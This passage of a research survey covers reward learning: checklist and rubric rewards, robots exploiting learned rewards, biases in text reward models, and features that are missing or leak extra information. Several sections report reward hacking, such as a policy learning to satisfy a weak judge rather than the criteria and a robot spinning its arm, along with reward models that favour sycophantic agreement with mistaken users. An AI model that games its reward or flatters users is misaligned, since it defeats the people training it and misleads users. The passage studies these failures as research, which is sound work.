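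The researchers used these scores to pick the better of two answers and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the results. They did the same with two end-to-end reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM. For two further comparisons, they used the same 72-billion-parameter judge without checklists, once to give a single overall score and once to rate four fixed qualities. InFoBench tests whether answers meet detailed requirements, while Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval compare answers to more general requests, and the results reported here for those two are corrected for style or length.

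| Source of the reward | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 78.1 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
| Skywork reward model | 82.0 | 50.3 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 83.5 | 46.4 | 38.1 |
| Judge, one overall score | 76.1 | 44.4 | 33.4 |
| Judge, four fixed criteria | 80.0 | 47.9 | 38.7 |
| Judge, checklist for each prompt | 84.1 | 48.4 | 37.1 |

Checklists were the only method that improved the model on all five of the paper's benchmarks. On FollowBench, another test of detailed instructions, they raised the share of answers that met every requirement from 71.4 to 75.3 percent, while Skywork lowered it to 69.5 and ArmoRM to 70.4. But Skywork was clearly better on general requests, so the paper's title is too broad. The tests on which checklists did best also score answers against lists of requirements, much as the training reward did.

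The last three rows show the effect of the criteria separately from the strength of the judge. Naming four fixed qualities instead of using a single overall rating improved all three scores. Writing new criteria for each prompt added another four points on InFoBench but made little difference on the general requests.

The checklist reward predicted preferences less well than the policies trained with it would suggest. On the hard chat questions of RewardBench it scored 80.7 percent, against 89.9 for Skywork and 76.8 for ArmoRM. On safety it scored 71.4 percent, against 93.0 for Skywork and 90.5 for ArmoRM. A reward model's benchmark accuracy is evidently a poor guide to the policy it will produce. The Skywork model in this comparison is older than Skywork-Reward-V2, so the result may not hold against the best current reward models.

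Weighting the criteria is a weak point of this approach. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) found that policies trained on rubrics for each prompt beat those trained on single overall ratings, but left learning the weights to future work. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) use a model from educational testing that treats each criterion like an exam question and estimates how well it separates good answers from poor ones. If every answer meets a criterion, that criterion doesn't help identify the best one, however many points it carries. The resulting policy scored 1.7 points higher on average than one trained with a standard method.

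### Training against a rubric for longer

Reinforcement learning puts more pressure on a rubric than picking the better of two answers does. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. One language model judged the answers during training. Every 25 steps, three stronger models checked the criteria that the policy had newly satisfied.

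When a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored answers to medical questions, all three stronger models rejected 39 percent of the new credit it gave early in training and 65 percent by the end. The policy was increasingly learning to satisfy the judge instead of the criteria. For example, the judge accepted answers that met only half of a two-part requirement. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the rejection rate stayed between 15 and 21 percent.

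The stronger judge solved only part of the problem. The three checking models preferred the trained policy's medical answers to the original model's on 85.8 percent of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original's on 78.4 percent when they judged without them. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

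Mahmoud and colleagues found a likely cause in the rubrics, where 90.2 percent of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something. For example, a rubric for a question about fever might give five points for mentioning fluids, three for listing warning signs and two for recommending a doctor. An answer that does all three earns full marks even if it also contains two false claims and 500 unnecessary words. Listing every way an answer could go wrong is much harder than listing what it should include. An end-to-end reward model can learn from comparisons to penalize padding without anyone naming it as a fault, although the voters and raters described earlier often rewarded length instead.

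A few fixed criteria may help. Viswanathan and colleagues saw their model start to write overviews of an answer instead of answering, so they added an item to every checklist requiring a direct response without irrelevant material. Training on criteria can also shorten answers. In *Autorubric* (2026), a policy trained on expert-curated criteria wrote answers 33 percent shorter, and the number that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30 out of 81. The policy's average training score peaked in the third pass through the data and then declined.

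## How learned rewards behave outside their training data

A learned reward eventually has to score behavior unlike anything people compared in the training data. Sometimes this happens because the world changes, as when a household buys a second laptop. Optimization also causes distribution shift, even if nothing else changes, because training moves the system's policy (its way of acting) toward whatever the reward model scores highly, including behavior that nobody has judged.

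### Why optimization leaves the data behind

Suppose a learned reward gives distance from the laptop a weight of 3 and accidentally gives the speed of the robot's wrist a weight of 0.05. In the movements people compared, distance ranged from 0 to 1 and wrist speed from 0 to 2. Wrist speed could change the reward by at most 0.1, which is too little to affect many predictions, so the reward would do well on new comparisons of the same kind. But if the motor can reach a speed of 100, spinning the wrist adds 5 to the reward, while the best possible detour around the laptop adds only 3. A robot that maximizes this reward will spin the mug, even above the laptop if that makes spinning easier.

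Developers of language models usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, use the standard formula for the best policy under this penalty:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(R̂(y)/β)

Here π₀(y) is the probability that the original model writes answer y, R̂ is the learned reward, and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original model gives one kind of bad answer once in 1,000 times, and the reward model scores it 7 points above everything else. With β at 1, optimization multiplies the odds of that kind of answer by exp(7), or about 1,100, so the optimized model gives it 52 percent of the time. A test set of 1,000 answers from the original model would contain about one example of it, so this error would barely lower the reward model's measured accuracy.

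### Accurate rewards, failing robots

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) is the most thorough controlled study of this problem. Its simulated robots had to move a fingertip to a target, feed a person with a spoon, or scratch an itch on a person's arm. For each task, the researchers trained an expert on a known true reward and recorded 324 of its movements, with the share of random actions ranging from 0 to 100 percent. They labeled all 52,326 possible pairs using the true reward, trained a joint learner on them, and tested it on 1,770 pairs of new movements. They then trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true one.

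| Task | Accuracy on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards scored the failing robots above the successful ones, so poor training of the robots can't explain these results. In the feeding task, the robot trained on the learned reward scored 277 points under that reward, while the robot that actually fed people scored 124.

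The reaching robot folded its arm and spun it very fast. The true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the effort of the motors, but good movements in the training data happened to be slightly faster, so the network gave the arm's speed a small positive weight. The learned reward correctly scored a folded arm below one that reached the target. But the robot learned to spin its arm far faster than any movement in the training data, and at that speed the reward for speed outweighed everything else.

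The feeding error involved an input that did matter, the spoon's position relative to the mouth. Nearly all the recorded movements approached from the front. If the spoon's coordinate is −10 centimeters in front of the face, 0 at the mouth and +10 behind it, a reward that rises with this coordinate ranks positions in front of the face exactly as a reward for closeness does. Past the mouth, a reward for closeness would fall, but the learned reward kept rising as the spoon moved toward the back of the person's head. The scratching robot's reward had a similar error. It also gave spurious weight to two of the arm's joints, so the robot turned the last section of its arm in circles near the itch.

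### High accuracy was a poor warning

More data raised accuracy on new pairs in all three tasks but had mixed effects on behavior. As the number of comparisons increased from 780 to 52,326, success in feeding rose from 6 to 60 percent, while success in scratching stayed below 2 percent. In reaching, accuracy rose from 93.9 to 96.6 percent and success from 4 to 10 percent, but the average true reward fell from −13 to −43 because spinning uses so much effort.

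The exception was a simulated running robot, whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, one of the network's inputs. With the largest dataset, the learned reward correctly scored the good policy above the policy trained on that learned reward, so the remaining failure came from the reinforcement learning. Similarly, Bobu and colleagues found that deep IRL learned a good reward for height above the table, a feature it hardly had to construct.

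Tien and colleagues also measured the distance between the learned and true rewards, ignoring differences that don't affect behavior. On situations in the training data, a larger network's reward was closer to the true reward than a smaller network's (0.21 against 0.23). On situations the robots reached after training, the larger network's reward was farther away (0.71 against 0.60).

Errors in the labels had a similar effect. When simulated raters chose according to the Bradley–Terry model instead of always picking the better movement, fewer than 3 percent of the labels were wrong. Accuracy on new pairs stayed as high as with perfect labels, but the resulting policies were far worse.

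These results affect how much weight the earlier experiments deserve. Calibrated features were better at predicting new choices, for example, but that doesn't establish that a robot using them would behave better. The tests in which robots planned paths or practiced a task, as with FERL and RAPL, are better evidence about behavior.

### Changing what the reward model can see

Tien and colleagues then varied the inputs to the reward model, which gives some indirect evidence about the two strategies.

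They first removed the inputs that the true reward does not use. In the reaching task, these were eight of the 13 inputs, including the joint angles and speeds. Removing them greatly improved the robot's behavior, almost in proportion to the number removed. This supports selecting features before learning the reward, as Masked IRL does with its masks. But in the feeding task, removing irrelevant inputs didn't clearly help, because the main error was in how the network used the spoon's position, which a mask can't correct.

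Results from a scratching task support constructing features in advance. A successful scratch requires the tool to touch the right spot, to have moved far enough since the last contact, and not to press too hard. The network received all the measurements needed to detect this, but it still failed after the researchers tried more data, larger networks, perfect labels and removing irrelevant inputs. Performance rose sharply only when they added an input recording whether the robot had just scratched successfully. The network had apparently learned simpler patterns that held throughout a movement, instead of a condition that combines several measurements at particular moments.

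The third experiment hid the inputs that described the food. A robot trained on the learned reward succeeded 97 percent of the time with those inputs and 4 percent without them. (The first figure is well above the 60 percent in the main test, so the two experiments aren't directly comparable.) Without the inputs, the robot brought the spoon to the person's mouth but spilled the food on the way. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99 percent of the time even though it couldn't see the food either, so a policy can sometimes do without a feature that its reward model needs. This result favors complete features, whichever strategy produces them.

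None of these experiments tests features taught by people. The researchers knew the formula for the true reward, so they could remove exactly the right inputs and compute "scratched" without error. Because "scratched" was part of the true reward, adding it as an input gave the network part of that formula. A person would need time to teach this feature and would make mistakes. It would also be hard to teach with a trace, because a successful scratch is a sudden event.

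Human teaching could also lead to the same feeding error. If every trace of "distance from the mouth" stays in front of the face, a network can fit them all with the same coordinate that the joint learner wrongly relied on.

### More varied data instead of better features

The other obvious remedy is to collect comparisons that expose the mistake. If people had compared a spoon at the mouth with a spoon behind the head, the feeding network would have had to learn the difference. This remedy keeps joint learning and changes only the data.

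The simplest version is to label comparisons of new behavior as the policy produces it, as Christiano and colleagues did. Tien and colleagues also tried this for 50 rounds. In each round, they took ten movements from the latest policy, labeled comparisons among them and with the older movements, and continued training both the reward and the policy. Prediction error remained very low, but the robot still performed poorly. They present this as a preliminary test, and it doesn't show that the approach fails in general, since Christiano and colleagues had taught many simulated robots in a similar way. Tien and colleagues also tried to keep the policy near the data by penalizing it when a second network could distinguish its behavior from the training movements. Performance got worse, apparently because the policy learned to exploit errors in the second network as well.

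Another version chooses the most informative comparisons from movements already recorded. To test it, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built six small grid worlds, described in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*. They use "reward confusion" to mean that a learned reward depends on a feature merely correlated with the right one. In three of the worlds, an agent walks to a goal carrying a glass of water, which ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. When agents walk straight to the goal and stop there, still water looks like the aim. In the other three, the goal is usually in one place, or the key to fetch is usually yellow, and the test changes the place or the colour.

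IMPEC keeps a ranked list of movements. It trains a network that represents uncertainty about its own parameters, then picks the movement whose place in the ranking would reduce that uncertainty most. A few comparisons with movements already on the list determine its place. Because the list is in order, that place also shows how the new movement compares with all the others. Ranking 30 movements without ties takes at least 108 yes-or-no answers and yields 435 pairwise comparisons.

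The table gives each method's average true reward over five runs, with the same number of comparisons for every method. The two other active methods pick individual pairs, one to gain the most information and the other to rule out the most candidate rewards.

| Task | Ordinary comparisons | Most information | Most rewards ruled out | IMPEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room, water | 12.9 | 7.3 | 14.7 | 18.1 |
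| Moving obstacles, water | 7.2 | 5.3 | 4.1 | 11.8 |
| Lava, water | 8.7 | 13.3 | 9.8 | 17.7 |
| Lava, usual goal position | 3.5 | 3.6 | 4.7 | 7.2 |
| Fetch the key | 10.6 | 9.9 | 10.8 | 11.5 |
| Go to the door | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

IMPEC had the highest average on five of the six tasks, mainly because fewer of its runs settled on the wrong goal. The evidence is modest, with p-values of up to 0.1 on those tasks, and every method did badly at finding the door. The two methods that chose individual pairs were often statistically indistinguishable from ordinary comparisons, so choosing the pairs did not reliably improve results on its own. IMPEC's ranking also makes it more sensitive to mistakes, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. One wrong answer can misplace a movement and produce many wrong pairs.

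No method can choose a comparison that the recordings don't contain. If no agent ever stops away from the goal, every question about still water also involves the goal. In an extreme example from Hwang and colleagues' tests with cubes, the larger cube was always the same color within each training task. A network trained on camera images of one task, pulling the larger cube, got every familiar pair right but only 5 percent of pairs after the colors were swapped. In a two-task version without images, going from 200 to 2,000 comparisons per task helped the ordinary network only slightly. With stated reasons, accuracy on swapped colors in the picking task reached 91 percent.

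### Ties as a lesson about features

In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) study a remedy of this kind for language models. They first distinguish two ways a feature such as length can mislead a learner. Preferred answers may be longer on average, or differences in length may correlate with differences in quality, so that the learner attributes some of quality's predictive power to length. Both problems depend on how the data was produced, so collecting more data from the same source won't remove them.

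Their remedy adds ties, which are pairs of answers of equal quality that differ in a spurious feature. Training picks the winner of each tie at random. If the model currently gives the longer answer a probability p of winning, the average push against its reliance on length is proportional to

(p − ½) × difference in length

When the model scores the longer answer 2 points higher, p is 0.88 and the first factor is 0.38. When the gap is 0.2 points, p is 0.55 and the factor is 0.05, so the tie with the larger gap has nearly eight times the effect for the same difference in length. Moya and colleagues therefore recommend training on the ties with the largest gaps. They also derive a more exact rule that accounts for how the rest of the model adjusts. In their tests, which included large language models, selected ties reduced reliance on spurious features about as much as a larger number of randomly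 chosen ties.

Whoever makes a tie has to know which feature is spurious and be able to change it without changing the quality of the answer. A tie between a short and a long version of the same answer indicates that length does not matter. This is information about features in the form of ordinary preference data, much like the "equal" answers that taught the kitchen robots to ignore distance when a mug is empty. In practice, then, improving the data and improving the features overlap.

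Choosing data well can also have drawbacks. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) uses active learning to collect preferences for language models more efficiently, but warns that this may amplify biases in the prompts, annotators or judges.

### Length, hedging and flattery in text reward models

Recent reward models for text still rely on such cues, though not always in the direction earlier work suggests. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of these models, including three Skywork-Reward-V2 models. For school mathematics problems, they wrote a concise correct answer, a wrong answer of similar length, and a correct answer of about 477 words, nearly three times as long. An unbiased reward model should score the long correct answer above the wrong one as often as it scores the concise correct answer above the wrong one.

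None of the five did. The oldest favored long answers, as expected. Several newer models favored short ones, and often scored a wrong answer above a correct but wordy one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected. The best Skywork model was among the overcorrected ones, although it had done well on RM-Bench's test of resistance to style. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) also describes ordinary reward models that score longer mathematical answers markedly lower.

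All five also penalized expressions of uncertainty. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percent. They scored a confident wrong answer higher than the same wrong answer with a hedge. To test for excessive agreement with users, Fein and colleagues selected questions that each model could answer correctly, then had the user suggest a wrong answer. The newer models scored the user's answer higher 24 to 58 percent of the time, and the oldest did so 63 percent of the time.

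Some of these biases have a simple correction inside the representation. To find the direction for hedging, Fein and colleagues average φ over hedged answers, subtract its average over direct ones, and scale the result to a length of 1. If p is this direction, the corrected features are

φ′ = φ − (p·φ) p

With a linear reward head, this is the same as removing the head's weight along p. The correction reduced the bias against hedging in all five models, and similar corrections helped with biases related to length and the position of an answer in a list. Average accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench 2 fell by less than one percentage point.

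The same approach failed for sycophancy. Fein and colleagues could not reduce agreement with mistaken users without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other problems. The models' features apparently do not separate what the user believes from what is correct well enough for a linear correction to work. A named criterion could in principle separate the two, although Gaebler and colleagues needed more information than the answer itself to measure sycophancy.

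### Removing one bias and getting another

Correcting one feature at a time can also make other behavior worse. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model with the best Skywork reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for every 100 tokens in an answer. With the strongest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56 to 41 percent, while the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Training with the same reward model but no penalty left accuracy and confidence where they had started, so the penalty caused the change.

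They interpret this as "reward bias substitution". Hedges take up words, and reward models already give confident answers higher scores, so an optimizer that can no longer raise the reward through length does so through confidence instead. The loss of accuracy is clear, but the rise in confidence is small. Shorter answers may also have hurt accuracy more directly, by leaving less room to work out the facts.

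Their mathematical result is more general. They construct four cases in which the reward model, the correction, the true reward and the test data are identical and only the original language model differs. After training, the correction succeeds in the first case, succeeds but introduces another bias in the second, swaps one bias for another without any gain in the third, and lowers true quality without introducing a new bias in the fourth. Every score computed on the test data is the same in all four, so to tell them apart a developer has to examine what the trained policies write and measure the other spurious features along with quality. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published studies of bias correction, and none reported all the evidence this requires.

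### When accuracy predicts the policy

Accuracy is still a useful guide if optimization is mild. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) scored 113 reward models on how often they picked the one correct answer out of four or, for some questions, ranked all the correct answers above the wrong ones. They then used each model to choose the best of 16 answers on a range of other tasks. The models' scores on the two tests had a correlation of 0.87.

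Best-of-16 selection can make any answer at most 16 times as likely as before. The bad answer in the earlier example, which the original model gave once in 1,000 times, would therefore appear at most 1.6 percent of the time, instead of 52 percent.

Reinforcement learning has no such limit, and the relationship was much weaker there. Malik and colleagues trained the same language model with 17 different reward models. Very low benchmark scores predicted poor results, but reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies, as long as they suited the training setup. Results were significantly worse when the reward model was built on a different family of language models than the policy, or was trained on different kinds of prompts. Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly improved the policy. Malik and colleagues advise developers to use a good reward model's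 training recipe on their own language model instead of downloading the top-ranked one.

*R-Align* (2026) compares two reward models that had similar benchmark scores and were used to train copies of the same 8-billion-parameter language model. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving on outside tests while the other collapsed.

Part of the explanation is that accuracy gives every mistake the same weight. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyzed which mistakes affect training. In the simplest version of their model, the score that determines an answer's probability changes at a rate of

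π(y) × (r(y) − average reward)

where π(y) is the answer's current probability. Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1 percent, a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.5 and a probability of 30 percent, and all other answers have a reward of 0. The average reward is 0.16. The best answer's score then rises at a rate of 0.0084 and the mediocre one's at 0.102, about 12 times as fast, so training can get stuck on mediocre answers for a long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer a 0, its score falls and the best answer gains ground. That mistake lowers accuracy but helps training.

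In this analysis, mistakes about very unlikely answers barely matter as long as training is limited. The longer the training, the rarer an answer has to be for this guarantee to hold, so a rare answer can still take over, as one did in the earlier example. The guarantee also assumes rewards between −1 and 1, so it doesn't cover the spinning arm, which could keep adding to its reward by going faster.

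Shang and colleagues used these ideas to build versions of accuracy that weight each mistake by how much it would harm a particular starting policy. Across several datasets and families of language models, these measures usually predicted the quality of the trained policy better than ordinary accuracy, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

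## When the secured features are missing or wrong

The most serious objection to learning features first is that no amount of feedback about the reward can recover what the features leave out. Suppose a robot has learned to measure height and tilt but not distance from the laptop, and its features are now frozen. Two paths with the same height and tilt get the same score whatever the weights, even if one crosses the laptop and the other goes around it. If a person is asked 1,000 times and chooses the detour all 1,000 times, the Bradley–Terry model still gives each path a 50% chance of being chosen. A joint learner given the positions of the mug and the laptop could learn the difference from the same answers.

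### How much a blind spot can cost

Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, put a number on this danger. In their model, the true reward is w\*·φ(s), where φ holds the teacher's features and the weights w\* have a total length of 1. The learner sees only Aφ(s), where the matrix A may drop some features or blend several into one. The teaching risk is

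risk(A) = max w\*·v, over all v with Av = 0 and ‖v‖ ≤ 1

Here v is a change in the true features that the learner can't detect, such as moving the mug toward the laptop at the same height and tilt. The risk is the largest effect such a change can have on the true reward, per unit of change. It is 0 if the learner's features can express the true reward and 1 if they can't express any part of it.

For the person whose weights on height, laptop distance and tilt are −1, 3 and −4, the length of the weights is √26, or about 5.1. Dividing by this length gives the following risks:

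| Features the robot lacks | Teaching risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Height | 0.20 |
| Laptop distance | 0.59 |
| Tilt | 0.78 |
| Laptop distance and tilt | 0.98 |

Haug and colleagues proved that the difference between the teacher's true reward and the learner's is less than

ε/σ + risk(A) × D

where ε limits how far the learner's feature totals are from the teacher's, as the learner sees them, and σ is the smallest factor by which A scales a visible difference. D is the largest distance between the feature totals of any two ways of acting. More demonstrations and better training can shrink ε, but the second term stays the same until somebody changes A.

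The bound can be loose. If each feature total runs from 0 to 1, D is at most √3, so the bound on the loss for a robot that lacks laptop distance can be as high as 5.2 in the original units. But laptop distance has a weight of 3 and a range of 1, so a robot that matches the teacher on height and tilt can't lose more than 3.

A perfect demonstration may not help such a learner. In one of the paper's examples, an agent moves along a row of five cells whose rewards rise from −1 on the left to 1 on the right, and the learner can tell only whether it is in the middle cell. The expert goes to the right end and moves back and forth between the last two cells. A learner that does the same at the left end visits the middle cell just as often, so by its own measure it has copied the expert perfectly. The teacher gets a better worst-case result by demonstrating mediocre behavior, moving between the middle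 cell and the one to its right, because the mirror image of that behavior loses less reward.

Haug and colleagues tested learners with random blind spots in grid worlds with 100 features. Performance varied less as the teaching risk fell, but learners often did well even at fairly high risk. Teaching the feature that reduced the risk most in each round worked consistently better than teaching random features. To compute the risk, however, the teacher has to know both the true weights and everything the learner can't see. A person at home knows neither, so the measure is more useful for explaining the danger than for detecting it in practice.

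### What optimization does to an omitted attribute

The teaching risk describes a learner that imitates a teacher. A system that optimizes an incomplete reward can do more damage, because it may use up whatever the reward omits. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes that a person values. More of any attribute is better, but they all draw on limited resources, and the reward includes only some of the attributes. If optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the system could score higher by taking resources from it and spending them on an attribute that the reward includes.

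Suppose the true value of a state is √a + √b + √c, and a + b + c can't exceed 3. The best choice is (1, 1, 1), with a value of 3. A reward of √a + √b, which omits c, leads to (1.5, 1.5, 0), whose true value is about 2.45. The person loses all of c, but the total loss is moderate because √c can't fall below zero.

With logarithms in place of the roots, the best choice is still (1, 1, 1), now with a value of 0. Optimizing log a + log b lowers the true value to −3.8 if c can fall to 0.01, and to −8.4 if c can fall to 0.0001. If c can get arbitrarily close to zero, the loss has no limit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved general conditions under which this happens. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or arbitrarily bad, and some omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

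Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, objects that this condition excludes every case in which there is a limit to how bad things can get, although an incomplete reward can do harm in those cases too, as in the square-root example. Under Neth's alternative condition, optimization eventually makes things worse if some omitted attribute starts above its minimum and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the starting point. Someone who starts at (1, 1, 1) in the square-root example therefore loses by using the incomplete reward, while someone who starts at (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), with a value of 2.12, gains from it even though c falls to zero.

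These results apply equally to a jointly trained reward that fails to learn an attribute. A complete list of features doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study rewards that increase with every attribute a person values but trade them off incorrectly. If the true value is log a + log b + log c, optimizing a reward that gives log c a hundredth of its proper weight leaves c at 0.015 and the true value at −3.4. Cross and colleagues prove that harmful rewards of this kind exist under broad conditions, but not that training is likely to produce them.

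### Detecting that a feature is missing

One reply to the objection is that a robot can notice when its features don't explain what people do, and then stop or ask for a new feature. Bobu and colleagues proposed a test for this in 2020. When a person pushes the arm, the robot works out how the push changes the features it knows. It then finds the weakest push that would have had the same effect on those features, and computes

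confidence = k / (2λ × (‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

where u is the actual push, u\* is the weakest equivalent one, k is the number of joints and λ is a constant for the cost of effort.

Suppose a robot with seven joints knows only about height, and λ is 1. One person pushes the arm almost straight down with a strength of 5. A push of strength 4.9 could have lowered it as much, so the confidence is about 3.5. Another person pushes with the same strength, but mostly sideways, to keep the coffee away from their clothes. This lowers the arm only as much as a push of strength 1 could have, so the confidence is about 0.15. Most of the second push did nothing to lower the arm, which suggests that the person wanted something else.

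The robot interprets these numbers by comparing them with confidence values from earlier pushes whose purpose the researchers knew. It then scales its learning by the probability that its features explain the new push, updating its weights as usual when that probability is one and leaving them unchanged when it is zero.

Bobu and colleagues tested this with 12 people who corrected a real robot arm that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, using the confidence estimate brought its paths significantly closer to the desired ones than always trusting the corrections did. When it had the feature, there was no significant difference. Participants also noticed less unintended learning, but they did not feel that the robot understood or completed the task better. The confidence estimate limits the damage from a missing feature but doesn't supply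 the feature.

A related method estimates the weights and the confidence together from demonstrations. Twelve people guided the robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot had features for efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. When people avoided the laptop, the method assigned high confidence to the right weights in 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they kept the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for, the method assigned low confidence to every set of weights.

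The method made two kinds of mistakes. When the person was in a different position, some of the paths that avoided them also avoided the laptop, and the robot became confident that the person cared about the laptop. The method also mistook normal human movement for a sign of a missing feature. Under the robot's formula, the ideal way to stay close to the table was to drop to it at once and then move along it. Most people came down gradually, so a single demonstration looked unexplained even though the robot had the right feature.

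Low confidence can mean that a feature is missing, that the person is clumsy, or that the robot has the wrong model of how people move. Bobu and colleagues say that their approach can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of the person. More data helped to some extent, because random clumsiness tends to average out, while a missing feature keeps shifting the demonstrations in a direction that the robot's features can't explain. When the researchers combined all 12 demonstrations, the robot identified closeness to the table as the aim, but combining the demonstrations that avoided the body made it even less confident.

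Detection also gets harder as the learner becomes more flexible. With three features, many pushes fit no set of weights, but with hundreds, some set will probably fit any single push. It then takes many varied corrections to show that no set fits them all. The test works best with a short list of features, which is also where omissions are most likely.

### Features that measure the wrong thing

A feature can also be present but wrong. People may label confident answers as factual, and so may language models used as raters. GPT-3.5 made this mistake when it gave an invented painter an above-average score for factuality. A network trained on such labels learns to measure something between factuality and confidence. Random labeling mistakes partly cancel out over many labels, but consistent ones become part of the feature.

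Errors in one feature also distort the weights of others. Suppose a person cares only about laptop distance, with a weight of 1, and tilt has a correlation of 0.8 with that distance. The robot measures tilt exactly, but its laptop feature contains random error with half the variance of the true distance. With unlimited data, linear regression then gives laptop distance a weight of 0.42 and tilt a weight of 0.47, because tilt carries some of the information about distance that the noisy feature has lost. More feedback about the reward makes the estimates of these weights more precise but doesn't correct them. The robot therefore rewards a tilted cup, much as it would if the laptop feature were missing.

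Checking the labels can reduce this problem, but accurate labels don't ensure that a network's score means only what its name suggests.

### Scores that carry extra information

In the concept bottleneck models of Koh and colleagues, the part of the network that makes the final prediction uses only the concept scores. This is supposed to exclude all other information, but a score is usually a number between 0 and 1, so it can carry more than a yes or no. A jointly trained network could give "near the laptop" a score of 0.9 when the mug is tilted and 0.8 when it is level. Both scores correctly indicate that the mug is near the laptop, but the reward head can still infer the tilt from the difference, a problem researchers call leakage.

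In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) tested a network that had no labels for one of the concepts it needed. The network had to predict whether at least two of three independent values were positive, but it received concept labels for only two of them. They measured accuracy as the chance of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one. The true labels of the two concepts allow an accuracy of at most 0.875, yet a jointly trained network with only those two concept scores reached 0.999, because each score also contained information about the third value.

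Margeloiu, Ashman and Bhatt (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found that learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. They blamed joint training for the extra information in the concepts and suggested learning them without reference to the final task. Mahinpei and colleagues showed that separate training isn't enough to keep the extra information out. They trained a network to recognize handwritten fours and fives, using images that contained neither digit. A second network then had to judge from the two scores alone whether a digit was odd or even. The true labels were useless for this, since every image was "not a four" and "not a five", but the second network was right 69 percent of the time. A score for how strongly an image resembles a four carries information about the image's shape, and therefore about which digit it is.

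Adding unlabeled scores for whatever the named concepts missed did not stop the leakage, and neither did training the scores to be uncorrelated. Switching to yes-or-no scores may not stop it either, because even a modest number of them can reveal a lot about the data.

Leakage weakens the objection that opened this section. If the score for one feature carries information about another, feedback about the reward may recover part of what the list left out. But then the features' names no longer reliably describe what their scores measure. A developer who lowers the weight on "near the laptop" may also change how the reward treats tilt. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out that replacing a leaky score with the correct value can make predictions worse, because it removes the extra information.

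Recent work has mostly tried to measure and restrict leakage. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* defines it as any accuracy beyond the best that the true concepts allow, and reports less of it when the designer limits which concepts can influence one another and the final prediction. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) compares predictions from the true concept labels with predictions from the learned scores, starting with the concepts that have least to do with the task. If the learned scores predict better, they contain extra information. In one illustration, a network that has to recognize men encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young".

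A low leakage score can mean that a model isn't using its concepts at all. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured how much more the concept scores reveal about the final answer, and about one another, than the true concepts do. One of the four designs scored almost zero on both measures, but only because it predicted the answer directly from the image and ignored its concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defends leakage on the grounds that forcing a prediction to rely on the concepts alone can greatly reduce accuracy. Whether leakage is acceptable depends on why the features have names. It defeats the purpose if people will use the features to inspect and correct the reward, but some leakage may be worth having if the names only help the network learn.

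### Whose features?

Even accurate labels reflect the views of the person who gave them. Separate reward heads can handle disagreement about how much a feature matters, but not about what it measures. In the kitchen study described earlier, people agreed that a robot should keep sharp utensils away from them but disagreed about where the danger zone ended. If a robot learns a single "safe distance" feature from everyone's answers, a person who wants a strict exclusion zone can't get one by raising that feature's weight.

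People can also disagree about which features belong on the list. Neth compares features to parties bargaining over fixed resources, where omitted features are parties without a representative. In the square-root example, a, b and c could stand for the concerns of three people who share a robot. If only the first two people helped choose the features, the third person's concern ends up at zero, even though nobody decided that it doesn't matter.

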